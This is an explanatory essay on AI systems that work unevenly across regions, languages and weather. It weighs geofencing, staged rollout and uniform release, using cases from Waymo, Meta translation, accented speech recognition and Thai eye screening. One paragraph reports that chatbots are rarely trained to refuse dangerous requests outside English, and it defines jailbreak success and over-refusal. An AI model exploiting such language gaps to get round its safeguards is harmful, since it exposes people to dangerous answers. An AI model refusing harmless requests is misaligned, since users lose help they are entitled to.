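# Uneven AI Reliability Across Regions: Geofencing, Staged Rollout and Uniform Release

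## How one system comes to work well in one place and badly in another

An AI system that one company offers across many countries, climates and languages rarely works equally well in all of them. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute to an actress who had died the day before, and Meta's automatic translation from Kannada turned it into news of his own death. The BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* reports that his office asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it improved. Meta apologised, but on the Friday the English text still described the actress as paying "his last respects".

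A setting is a combination of conditions in which people use a system, such as climate, language, dialect and level of infrastructure. Regions matter because these conditions change together from one region to another. A product moved from Phoenix to Oslo must handle different weather, speech and road markings. A weak setting is one in which the system fails much more often than it does on average. The deployer is the organisation that decides where, when and to whom to offer the system, whether or not it built the system. It also decides what to do about weak settings.

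Deployers can choose among three broad policies. Geofencing means offering a system only in places or conditions where it has been shown to work. The limits can be set by weather or language as well as by location. The suspension that Siddaramaiah's office wanted, for example, would have been a limit by language that excluded Kannada. Makers of automated vehicles write such limits down as an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A vehicle that can no longer drive safely must reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Under staged rollout, the deployer extends the system step by step and requires evidence from each step before taking the next. Uniform release offers the same system to everyone at the same time.

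Deployers combine geofencing, staged rollout and uniform release, so the practical argument is about how much of each to use and in which settings. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, describes a single driving system for all its cities, with guidelines on when the cars run that depend on local conditions (*Creating an all-weather Driver*, 2025). In Denver, the company opened rides to selected users of its app on 1 September 2026 and planned to add others on a rolling basis (Prentzel, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, 2026). It stopped service in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain on 18 November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and paused again five days later ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

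### Where the unevenness comes from

Developers train a machine-learning system on a large collection of images, recordings or text, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit that collection. Training usually reduces the total error over all the examples, so conditions that are rare in the collection have little influence on the system and missing ones have none. Performance in a new setting then depends on how much of what the system learned carries over.

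Bad weather is a good example because researchers can deliberately leave it out of the training pictures. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors, programs that find cars and people in camera images, on 12,424 clear daytime pictures, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The accuracy score of YOLO11m, the most accurate detector in clear weather, did not fall in fog, but it fell by about 24% in rain and in snow, and by 54% at night. In snow, its score for buses fell by 58%, while its score for cars did not fall.

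The training pictures contained 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses. All five detectors lose more in snow on the types of object with fewer training examples, with the smallest losses for cars, followed by pedestrians, trucks and buses. That fits the account above, though Mahin and colleagues point to shape, size and contrast, and the exact figure for buses is unreliable because the snow pictures contained only 68 of them. The clear and bad-weather pictures also come from different collections, so unfamiliar streets and cameras may explain part of the loss. Driverless cars usually have radar and laser sensors as well, so these losses don't show how much worse the whole car performs.

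Speech recognition can be much less accurate for some dialects than for others. Accuracy is usually measured by word error rate (WER), which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "turn left at the old mill" and the transcript reads "turn left at old hill", one of the six words is missing and another is wrong, so the WER is 33%. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded role-played customer calls in fourteen English accents and ran twelve openly available recognisers on them. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had a WER of 5.0% for General American speech and 11.1% for Scottish.

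One might suspect that some varieties are simply harder to transcribe. Work on Jamaican Patois suggests that missing data explains much of the trouble. Madden and colleagues, whose results appear in *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on sorting Caribbean emergency calls by urgency, collected about 43 hours of Patois speech. OpenAI's Whisper Large recogniser had a WER of 89% on Patois; a smaller version of Whisper, after extra training on Patois recordings, had 30%. That is still nearly one word in three, but most of the original error went away without a bigger model. (The racial gaps that researchers have measured in American speech recognition are another case of one system serving speakers of the same language unequally.)

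How well an AI system handles a dialect it has no data for depends on how closely that dialect resembles one with more data. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) tested the translation and speech systems of the time and found that closeness to a well-resourced dialect predicted quality better than the number or wealth of the speakers did. For translation into English, performance had a correlation of 0.69 with similarity of vocabulary and −0.13 with population size. Translation models that did better on the standard dialect also showed steeper drops on the others, though speech systems did not follow that pattern. The models are old now, but the translation result is a reason not to assume that a better headline score means better service for everyone.

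Whole languages differ in the same way. A less-resourced language (many papers say "low-resource") has little text or speech available for training, so a system may serve it badly even if many people speak it. Kannada, for example, had some 45 million first-language speakers in the early 2010s, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

For chatbots, the weakness can extend to safety. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that developers rarely train language models to refuse dangerous requests in languages other than English. Researchers measure the result with the unsafe response rate, also called the attack or jailbreak success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The opposite fault is over-refusal,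 which is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The two rates should be read together because a model that refused everything would have an unsafe response rate of zero but be useless.

Unlike the other examples, infrastructure can change within minutes. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the jams. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. A trial with one car at one junction would not have revealed the problem, because each car could handle a dark signal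 and the confirmation process was strained only when many cars used it at once.

### How an average hides a weak setting

An aggregate score averages a system's performance over all its uses or test items. Suppose that 95% of use is in a strong setting with a 2% error rate, and 5% is in a weak setting with a 30% error rate. The average error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, which looks respectable even though people in the weak setting meet errors fifteen times as often as everyone else. The table shows how various changes would affect the average.

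| Change | Error in strong setting | Error in weak setting | Weak setting's share of use | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Halve the error in the strong setting | 1% | 30% | 5% | 2.45% |
| Halve the error in the weak setting | 2% | 15% | 5% | 2.65% |
| Half the use in the weak setting stops | 2% | 30% | 2.6% | 2.72% |
| Withdraw from the weak setting | 2% | none | 0% | 2% |

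A team that aims to lower the average error rate will work on the strong setting, because that setting contributes 1.9 of the 3.4 points and the weak one only 1.5. Halving errors in the strong setting therefore lowers the average more than halving them in the weak one. At these error rates, the weak setting becomes the better target only once it makes up more than 6.25% of use.

The last two rows are more troubling because the average improves without any repair to the system. If half the people in the weak setting give up on the product, the average improves almost as much as if the team had halved the errors there. Withdrawing from the setting altogether improves the average more than either repair. An improved average is therefore poor evidence that a geofence was a good idea, since excluding any weak setting improves the average.

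The comparison assumes that halving the error rate takes the same effort in both settings, which may not be true. Reaching an error rate of 2% has often taken years of work, while the Patois result came from a modest collection of recordings. A team that counted errors removed per hour of work might well start with the setting where the system performs worse.

Real averages behave like the one in the invented example. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has an average WER of 8.3% across the fourteen accents Beck and colleagues tested, with every accent weighted equally. A call centre with nine General American callers for each Scottish one would have an average of about 5.6%, which is close to the American figure and half the Scottish one. A better average can also come with a larger gap between accents. In the same test, NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 averaged 9.2% and its Canary-1B v2 averaged 11.2%, but Parakeet's WER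 on its worst accent was about 2.5 times that on its best, compared with about 2.3 times for Canary.

Standard tests make this worse because they include so little material from the settings where systems do badly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the English tests that developers had reported for prominent speech models and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accent diversity at all. Where minority accents do appear, they can be too small a part of the material to change the average WER much. In one widely used collection, accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. If a new model's WER on those hours rose by 40 points, the average over the whole collection would rise by about 0.6 points.

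By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, and its newest system drew on more than 100 million driverless miles. When snow accounts for less than a thousandth of the miles, driving in it could be very dangerous without noticeably changing the overall crash rate per mile.

The obvious remedy is to publish results for each setting alongside the overall score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting safety results by language instead of as a single aggregate score, and *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a multilingual speech test, includes ten hours of speech for each of six Chinese dialects and six English accents. Such breakdowns only help with the settings that testers thought to include.

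### One defect in every place on the same day

A second disadvantage of serving everyone from one system is that many failures can happen at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but whatever triggers a software fault in one car can trigger it in every other car running the same software. A large city can cope with a hundred stalled cars spread over a year, but not in one evening. Late on 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, were stranded in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) quoted the police, who described a "system failure", and a traffic officer, who counted at least 100 vehicles.

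A shared defect can also go unnoticed for a long time if it appears only under certain conditions. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in six American cities after its cars had driven onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Cars in dry cities had the same defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) puts the affected share of 3,791 vehicles at 100%. Good results in a dry city would not have shown whether the cars there had the defect. The advantage of shared software is that a repair or a new restriction can reach every vehicle as quickly as a defect can.

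### Where the three policies part

Much of the disagreement over these policies is about facts, including how large the gaps in current systems are. If newer models have closed most of them, a geofence keeps people out for little benefit, but if the gaps persist, uniform release gives some users a much worse product under the same name. In speech recognition, Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems from 2021 to 2025 and found no reliable narrowing of the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents.

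It also matters whether good tests let a deployer measure reliability in a weak setting before releasing the system there. If failures appear only in use, some users have to use the system before its failures are known, and staged rollout can keep that group small. Geofencing depends on the system staying within its limits while it is running. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise deep water before driving into it.

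Uniform release exposes people to errors in places where the system works badly, while geofencing leaves the same people without the service, sometimes for years. Error rates do not count people who were never offered the system, so the harm from waiting has to be measured separately.

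## The case for geofencing

Supporters of geofencing argue that a deployer should not offer a service where nobody has shown that it works, because the people there never agreed to be test subjects. For example, a company that collects data by running driverless taxis in such a place puts road workers at risk if a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, and unlike the passengers, those workers did not choose to take part.

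The case for geofencing is strongest where failures are severe. Suppose a successful trip does 1 unit of good and a failed one does 1,000 units of harm. The service does more good than harm only if fewer than about one trip in 1,000 fails, and a company with no record of driving in snow cannot know whether its cars meet that standard in snow. If a failure does only 10 units of harm, as a garbled restaurant review might, the service can fail up to one time in eleven without doing more harm than good, so a rough estimate of its reliability may be enough.

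Geofencing also needs a boundary that people can state and the system can detect. "Dry roads only" works if the car can detect whether a road is wet, but "only where the system is reliable" doesn't specify a condition that anyone can check.

Finally, supporters want a service to stay blocked in a region until its deployer provides evidence that it is safe there, so doubtful cases stay blocked. Most countries treat new medicines this way. If services were allowed by default, critics would have to show that a service is dangerous, usually by pointing to accidents, even though the deployer holds most of the data.

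Roads already expose people to risks they never accepted. Nobody asks pedestrians before a seventeen-year-old gets a driving licence. But the state makes the seventeen-year-old pass a test, and a permit for driverless cars can be seen as the same kind of collective consent. How much consent it amounts to depends on the procedure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits there, and its 2026 rules require a manufacturer to tell local authorities in writing which roads its cars will use, at what hours and from what date, but don't require the authorities to agree. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, allows more of a say. Anyone had twenty days to protest Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), which requested approval of a passenger safety plan for a larger territory.

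### How a limit is written

The operational design domain is the most developed form of geofence. A manufacturer first lists the conditions that could affect driving. An international standard, *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503), arranges them in a hierarchy so that different companies describe their domains in the same way. The manufacturer then decides which conditions to include, works out how the vehicle will recognise the excluded ones, and specifies what it will do when it encounters them. The domain also determines the tests, since a car whose domain includes fog needs testing in fog.

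The operating domain in Waymo's filing, which the DMV approved in November 2025, covers freeways, city streets and rural roads within a mapped part of California, at every speed limit and at all hours. It includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". The statement sets no threshold for snow depth or the share of road covered, so an outsider could not tell whether a dusting on side streets would rule out driverless operation.

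The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out in detail what must happen at the edge. Article 2(16) counts environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as part of the domain. Annex II then requires the system to:

1. check that conditions allow it to start driving itself;
2. recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels, the time of day, lane markings and the type of road, as well as the geographical area where that applies;
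3. anticipate that it is about to leave its domain, and detect when a condition no longer holds;
4. come to a standstill in the safest possible place at the boundary, signalling to other traffic and warning any operator;
5. stay there until its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

The vehicle should aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 100 km/h at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres, so anticipating the edge matters. A car that detects deep snow only after entering it will have to stop there. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Waymo has compared its weather stops to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. One motorcyclist can do that easily, but a snowstorm reaches hundreds of taxis in the same hour, and each needs somewhere to stop.

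All this assumes that the car notices the edge, which Waymo's cars did not always do when they met flooded roads.

### Who sets the limits

In Europe, the manufacturer establishes the conditions and boundaries, including any weather limits, under point 3.1.4 of Annex II, and an authority then examines them. California's procedure looks similar on paper. Press accounts, however, tend to draw a sharp contrast between American companies that choose their own weather limits and European ones that must have theirs approved. TNW, for instance, describes Europe's weather limit as "not a company judgement call", which is only half right because the manufacturer sets the limit before the authority examines it.

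| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limits | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who accepts them | The DMV, in a deployment permit | A type-approval authority, for each type of vehicle |
| Weather | The manufacturer names conditions its cars cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or black ice | The vehicle must recognise rain, snow and fog |
| At the edge | The manufacturer describes the response, which may be a safe stop | The vehicle must make a safe stop |
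| Fleet size | The DMV can impose a limit for safety | 1,500 registrations of a type per year |

European type approval uses spot checks and tests to assess the manufacturer's safety case. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual that states restrictions (the regulation's example is "no snow"), and the manual becomes an annex to the approval certificate. Member states can still regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic, so approval alone does not allow a vehicle to operate in every city.

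In California, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has disclosed. Before a first deployment permit, the California DMV requires 50,000 test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". To change the permit's limits later, the manufacturer needs an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 miles. Because these totals cover the whole domain, a company could drive most of the miles in sunny weather.

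A company can narrow its limits much more freely than it can widen them. In its filing, Waymo reserves the right to change operating parameters for some or all of its cars at various times, including in certain weather. The approved domain already included all rain, so Waymo itself chose to stop Bay Area service before the storms of late November 2026, and ABC News quotes the company as saying that it acted "proactively". An American company sets its weather limits in the sense that its permit is broad and it decides each day how much of it to use. A European approval that covered all rain would leave a company with much the same discretion, so the breadth of the approved domain matters more than whether the authority is American or European.

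A broad domain also brings back the averaging problem. The European Commission forbids "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the domain. A footnote suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Suppose a vehicle spends 1% of its hours in snow, where it causes 30 deaths per ten million hours, and causes 0.6 in all other conditions. Its average is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.89, which meets the target even though its death rate in snow is 30 times the target. An authority could object by citing the words "comparable situations", but it would need figures for snow alone. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by excluding snow until it has those figures.

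Authorities can also set limits themselves. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the new rules let the department restrict a company's fleet size, operating locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

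### California closes the freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department changed both of the company's driverless permits, for public service and for testing. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones.

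Waymo's freeway incidents recurred after a pause in service. The company stopped freeway rides in May after several cars drove into closed sections, and began to return in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In between, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there were no collisions, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

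Waymo also had a good overall record. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. In its January filing, however, it said its published comparison used human crash rates on surface streets, so the figure would be poor evidence about freeways. Even an excellent freeway average could hide problems at construction closures, which account for few of the miles.

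The freeway limit is much wider than the defect, since most freeway miles have no construction on them. A DMV rule barring the cars only from construction zones would have relied on the ability that was in doubt, because the cars had entered those zones after failing to recognise or respect the closures. A car can determine from its map whether it is on a freeway. Geofences often have to follow the nearest boundary that the system can detect reliably, so passengers lose some good service. Better detection of closures would allow a smaller geofence.

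Waymo went further than the order and stopped all its freeway rides, which had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but a weakness in shared software would affect cars in those states too. Waymo told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

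To resume freeway rides, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and on 23 November ABC News mentioned no end to the ban. Rides on ordinary streets continue, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

For supporters of geofencing, the episode is mainly a warning about how limits are lifted. The cars returned to freeways in the summer after corrective measures, but by November they were entering closures again, so the evidence in July that the measures worked was evidently too weak. The case also shows that the first fence was temporary and that a regulator will redraw one when it has to. Because the reported incidents caused no injuries, we cannot use it to measure how much harm the ban has prevented.

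### Lists of supported languages

A limit by language should be easier to enforce than one by weather. Software can usually identify the language of a text before processing it and decline the request immediately, while a self-driving car that runs into bad weather has to find a safe place to stop. Yet developers that publish lists of supported languages often don't block requests in other languages.

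Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, listed eight supported languages, including Hindi and Thai. It described use in any other language as out of scope and warned that the model might still produce text in languages where its performance fell short of Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. Developers could adapt the model to more languages if they took responsibility for the results. Because anyone could download Llama and run it on their own machines, Meta could not make it refuse a prompt in Kannada. The list was therefore only a disclaimer, but developers could use it to see which languages Meta's assurances covered.

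In 2024, OpenAI's guide to its speech-to-text service was looser still. It listed only languages with a word error rate below 50%, including Kannada, so a language could qualify even if the service got nearly every second word wrong. This list was a disclaimer as well, because the service would also transcribe unlisted languages, with a warning that the quality would be low.

OpenAI did enforce a different list at the time, its list of supported countries. It warned that it could block or suspend accounts used from anywhere else. But the list had little to do with how well a model worked for people in a given country. It included all of India, whether users wrote in English or Kannada.

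These documents are two years old and companies revise such pages often, so they are better evidence of how a list can work than of what any provider supports today. Sending the system a request in an unlisted language can show whether a current list is enforced. If the system answers as usual, the list is only advice. The suspension that Siddaramaiah's office asked of Meta would have been a real limit, because readers would have seen the original Kannada post without an English version.

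Restricting a system by dialect is harder than restricting it by language. If a speaker of Jamaican Patois picks "English" from a menu, a list of supported languages would let the call through, however badly the system transcribes Patois. To catch such calls, the system would have to detect that it was transcribing badly and transfer them to a person. A self-driving car has the same problem with construction zones, but it can fall back on a map, and the phone system has no equivalent.

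The premise that errors cause severe harm is also weaker for much of this software. A mistranslated holiday post is a nuisance, and a reader who knows the translation is unreliable may still prefer it to nothing. The argument still largely holds for emergency calls and medical consultations. It would therefore make sense to restrict translation by use as well as by language, for example by allowing Kannada translation for casual use but not for official announcements of deaths.

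### Profit and permanence

Critics say that companies draw geofences around the places that make money. A company that sets its own limits can cite safety when it leaves out unprofitable areas. Waymo's service in California gives this suspicion some support, since it covers less than the state permits. In November 2025 the DMV extended the permitted area well beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, so DMV approval was no longer holding up service in the new areas. But CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company had announced no timetable for those areas as a whole, only that San Diego would be next.

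Safety may still explain part of the gap. Waymo says it completes a validation process before its cars drive without a human driver in any new area. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay comes from that process and how much from the expected number of fares. Deployers could fix this by publishing the reason for each limit and the evidence they would need to lift it. Outsiders could then check those reasons against the company's services elsewhere. For example, a company whose cars run in heavy rain in one city could not cite rain alone as its reason for staying out of another, although poor drainage there might be a good reason.

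Abolishing geofences would not remove the profit motive. A robotaxi company with no limits would still put its cars where the passengers are. Serving one more user of translation or speech recognition costs very little, and commercial neglect there means that nobody pays for testing and repair.

The worry that a fence may never move is harder to answer. Some fences do move. California has expanded the permitted area, and Europe is moving more slowly on its limit on fleet size. The 1,500-vehicle cap has applied since 2022, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift it, starting with cars that park themselves at very low speed. But moving a fence costs money. Driving 25,000 test miles is a minor expense for a company entering a large city. The company may never recover the cost of proving its system in a small town with long winters,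 or in a language whose speakers buy little.

Excluding people can also prolong the weakness that justified excluding them, because a service collects no recordings, corrections or complaints from people it turns away. Supporters of geofencing can answer that companies can collect data without a public release. Waymo's specialists are still gathering experience on freeways that its driverless cars are not allowed to use. The Patois result suggests that even a modest collection of recordings can help a lot, and a company can ask and pay speakers to make one. This fits the argument from consent well, because the people doing the testing have agreed to take part.

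However, a geofence does not require anyone to do that work. Waymo has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways. Where a company has no such reason, a geofence without a funded test programme and a review date is hard to tell from a decision to leave the area.

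## The case for staged rollout

Supporters of staged rollout want every geofence to come with a plan for moving it. They argue that the deployer should enter a new setting early, with few users and close supervision, because some failures appear only in real use.

Such failures often come from local conditions. In 2023, several Waymo cars pulled over in heavy fog in San Francisco and held up traffic, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo's driverless cars will face big test in Denver*. Pulling over is a sensible response for a car that cannot see, so a test of one car in fog might well have looked like a success, as it might have with San Francisco's dark traffic lights.

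Starting small limits the damage while a company finds and repairs a fault. Suppose a fault spoils one trip in 2,000 and takes two weeks to repair. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day will have about 7 bad trips in that time, and a fleet making 20,000 a day will have about 140. The larger fleet would notice the fault within a day, so the small fleet's advantage is mostly that it has fewer bad trips during diagnosis and repair. A small fleet is a poor test for faults that appear only when many cars operate at once, which is a reason to grow in several steps instead of jumping from a pilot to full service.

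### An eye test in Thai clinics

Google's use of AI to screen for diabetic eye disease in Thailand is a well-documented example. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Nurses in Thailand's screening programme photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had built a system that graded such photographs within minutes, about as accurately as specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics before and after the system arrived (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

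In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 photographs through the system, and it rejected 393 of them (21%) as too poor to grade. Good photographs are easier to take in a dark room, where the pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist, often on another day and at another clinic. Each photograph could also take 60 to 90 seconds to upload over a slow internet connection, and a two-hour outage at one clinic cut the number of patients screened that day from about 200 to 100.

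None of this involved a wrong diagnosis. Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is a reasonable safeguard, but it is a serious burden for a patient who lives far from a specialist. A test that measured only the accuracy of the grades would have missed the problem. If the system rejects 21% of photographs and 95% of the grades it gives are correct, only 75 of every 100 photographs receive a correct grade.

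Google was still running a study in a limited number of clinics, so it could change the procedure. Specialists began reviewing rejected photographs alongside patients' records before asking anyone to travel. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported that the system's grading caught 91% of sight-threatening cases among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, while retina specialists caught 85%. In 2024 Google licensed the system to partners in Thailand and India, who aimed to provide six million screenings over ten years. The 21% rejection rate comes from the clinics and software of 2018 and 2019, so it would be a poor estimate of today's rate.

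The episode supports early field trials, even though the first patients made unnecessary trips. A longer laboratory study using clear photographs would not have prevented those trips.

### The parts of a stage

A well-designed stage has a limited group of users, a stated measure, a threshold for expanding access and a condition for pulling back. For driverless taxis in snow, the group might be employees riding in twenty cars. The measure might be how often a car slides, blocks traffic or needs rescuing per thousand miles of snow-covered road. The company might admit the public once the rate had stayed below one incident per thousand miles over 20,000 miles of such road, and put specialists back behind the wheel after any injury to which the car's driving contributed. These numbers are illustrative. A company often needs a discouraging amount of driving before such a rate is statistically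 reliable.

The trial group has to come from the setting where reliability is in doubt, so a trial of Kannada translation needs Kannada readers. Software companies often release a feature to a random 1% of users first, which limits the harm but brings back the averaging problem. In the earlier example, where the average error rate was 3.4%, a company that required a rate below 4% would release the feature to everyone, despite the 30% error rate in the weak setting.

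The company should choose the measure before the stage begins, because an awkward event is easy to explain away afterwards. Shortly before the Denver launch, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian and was cited for following too closely, as Hannah Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. This crash counts if the measure is all crashes, but not if it is only crashes that the car caused. Either measure is defensible, but a company that chooses after the crash has an obvious interest in picking the one that excludes it.

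Measures should also be rates, such as crashes per mile. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that American operators of automated driving systems recorded about 120 crashes a month in early 2026, up from 85 a month in 2025. Fleets were also growing. A retreat trigger of 100 crashes a month would have forced a retreat even if crashes per mile were falling.

A company also needs to commit in advance to the conditions under which it will scale back a rollout, because scaling back costs money and annoys customers. Waymo, for example, suspended driverless freeway rides in November 2026 only after California's regulator stepped in, according to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026).

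### A year in Denver

Waymo's launch in Denver is an example of staged rollout. The company chose the city partly for its snow. Denver averages about 56 inches a year (47 at its airport), while Nashville, previously the coldest city with Waymo service, gets less than five, according to TNW. In July 2025, two months before the cars arrived in Denver, a Waymo product director told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated the Waymo Driver for fully driverless operations" in snow, The Denver Gazette reports.

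| Stage | Began | Who was in the car | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping and data collection | September 2025 | Staff, driving | Autumn and winter |
| Self-driving with a specialist at the wheel | After early December 2025 | Staff, supervising | Winter to early summer |
| Driverless rides for employees | July 2026 | Employees, or nobody | Summer |
| Driverless rides for selected members of the public | 1 September 2026 | App users chosen by Waymo | Late summer onwards |

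The first stage of Waymo's Denver rollout involved about a dozen cars (CBS News Colorado, *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver*). In December 2025 the company had not set a date for the second (Axios, *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026*, 2025). On 8 July 2026 it announced employee rides in Denver and three other cities (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). By late August, dozens of its new Ojai vans had been carrying employees around Denver for more than a month, and they often drove with nobody inside (Chuang, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, 2026). The public service then opened with dozens of cars covering 60 square miles, and its first riders came from the tens of thousands of people who had downloaded the app (Prentzel).

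The Denver rollout clearly used limited groups, but the stage in which employees rode without a driver lasted less than eight weeks, all in summer. Even in an ordinary winter, the cars would have been tested in snow only with a person at the wheel, ready to take over.

Waymo had published a separate method for snow in October 2025. It has four steps:

1. Study the range of winter conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to patches of ice, by driving in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
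2. Build one system for every city. It distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, adjusts its speed and braking when it detects less grip, and keeps its sensors clear with heat and automatic cleaning.
3. Validate the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation, which can include events as rare as a snowstorm in New Orleans.
4. Expand the service, with guidelines on when cars will operate in local conditions.

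The third step addresses the scarcity of dangerous weather well, because Waymo can practise for a blizzard in New Orleans without waiting for one. However, Waymo gave no figure in this method for how well the cars must drive in snow before it moves to the fourth step. The company has a formal safety review before deployment, and Waymo (2026) refers readers to a paper on its acceptance criteria. In its launch announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), the company cited months of validation on local streets and 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. It did not mention snow, and a record built up mostly in warm cities cannot show how well the cars drive in it.

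### A winter with little snow

Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, as the local reporter Hannah Metzger wrote in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*. Some snow fell, and in March 2026 Waymo released videos of its cars driving through snow in Denver and five other cities. But the stage that should have tested the cars in a Denver winter included very little winter weather.

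A stage provides evidence only about conditions that occurred during it. Months of good driving in dry weather helped show how the cars handle Denver's junctions, signs and drivers, but revealed almost nothing about how they would handle the same junctions under ice. Another year of dry weather would not have helped much more.

Waymo replied that its cars were getting winter experience elsewhere, including snowstorms in Minneapolis, lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast. "What one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet," the company said in a statement quoted in Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. Waymo had begun driving in Minneapolis in November 2025, according to another *From the road* post (2025), and said in its Detroit announcement (2025) that it regularly tested there in winter.

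Much of this reply is right. The cars share software, snow hides lane markings in Minneapolis as well as in Denver, and a company whose system needs experience in snow should seek it out. But the reply describes what the system has learned, while a stage is supposed to test whether it has learned enough. That test requires a failure rate in snow, preferably measured on driving not used in training. Waymo gave no such figure in its reply.

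Some winter problems are also local. Snow in Denver often melts by day and refreezes at night. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Metzger that these vehicles struggle with inconsistent ploughing and that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Waymo was still working on how to pick people up around snowbanks, when to charge cars in freezing weather and how to fit its service around local road closures. Experience in Minneapolis should help a car recognise snowbanks, but their location depends on how each city clears its streets.

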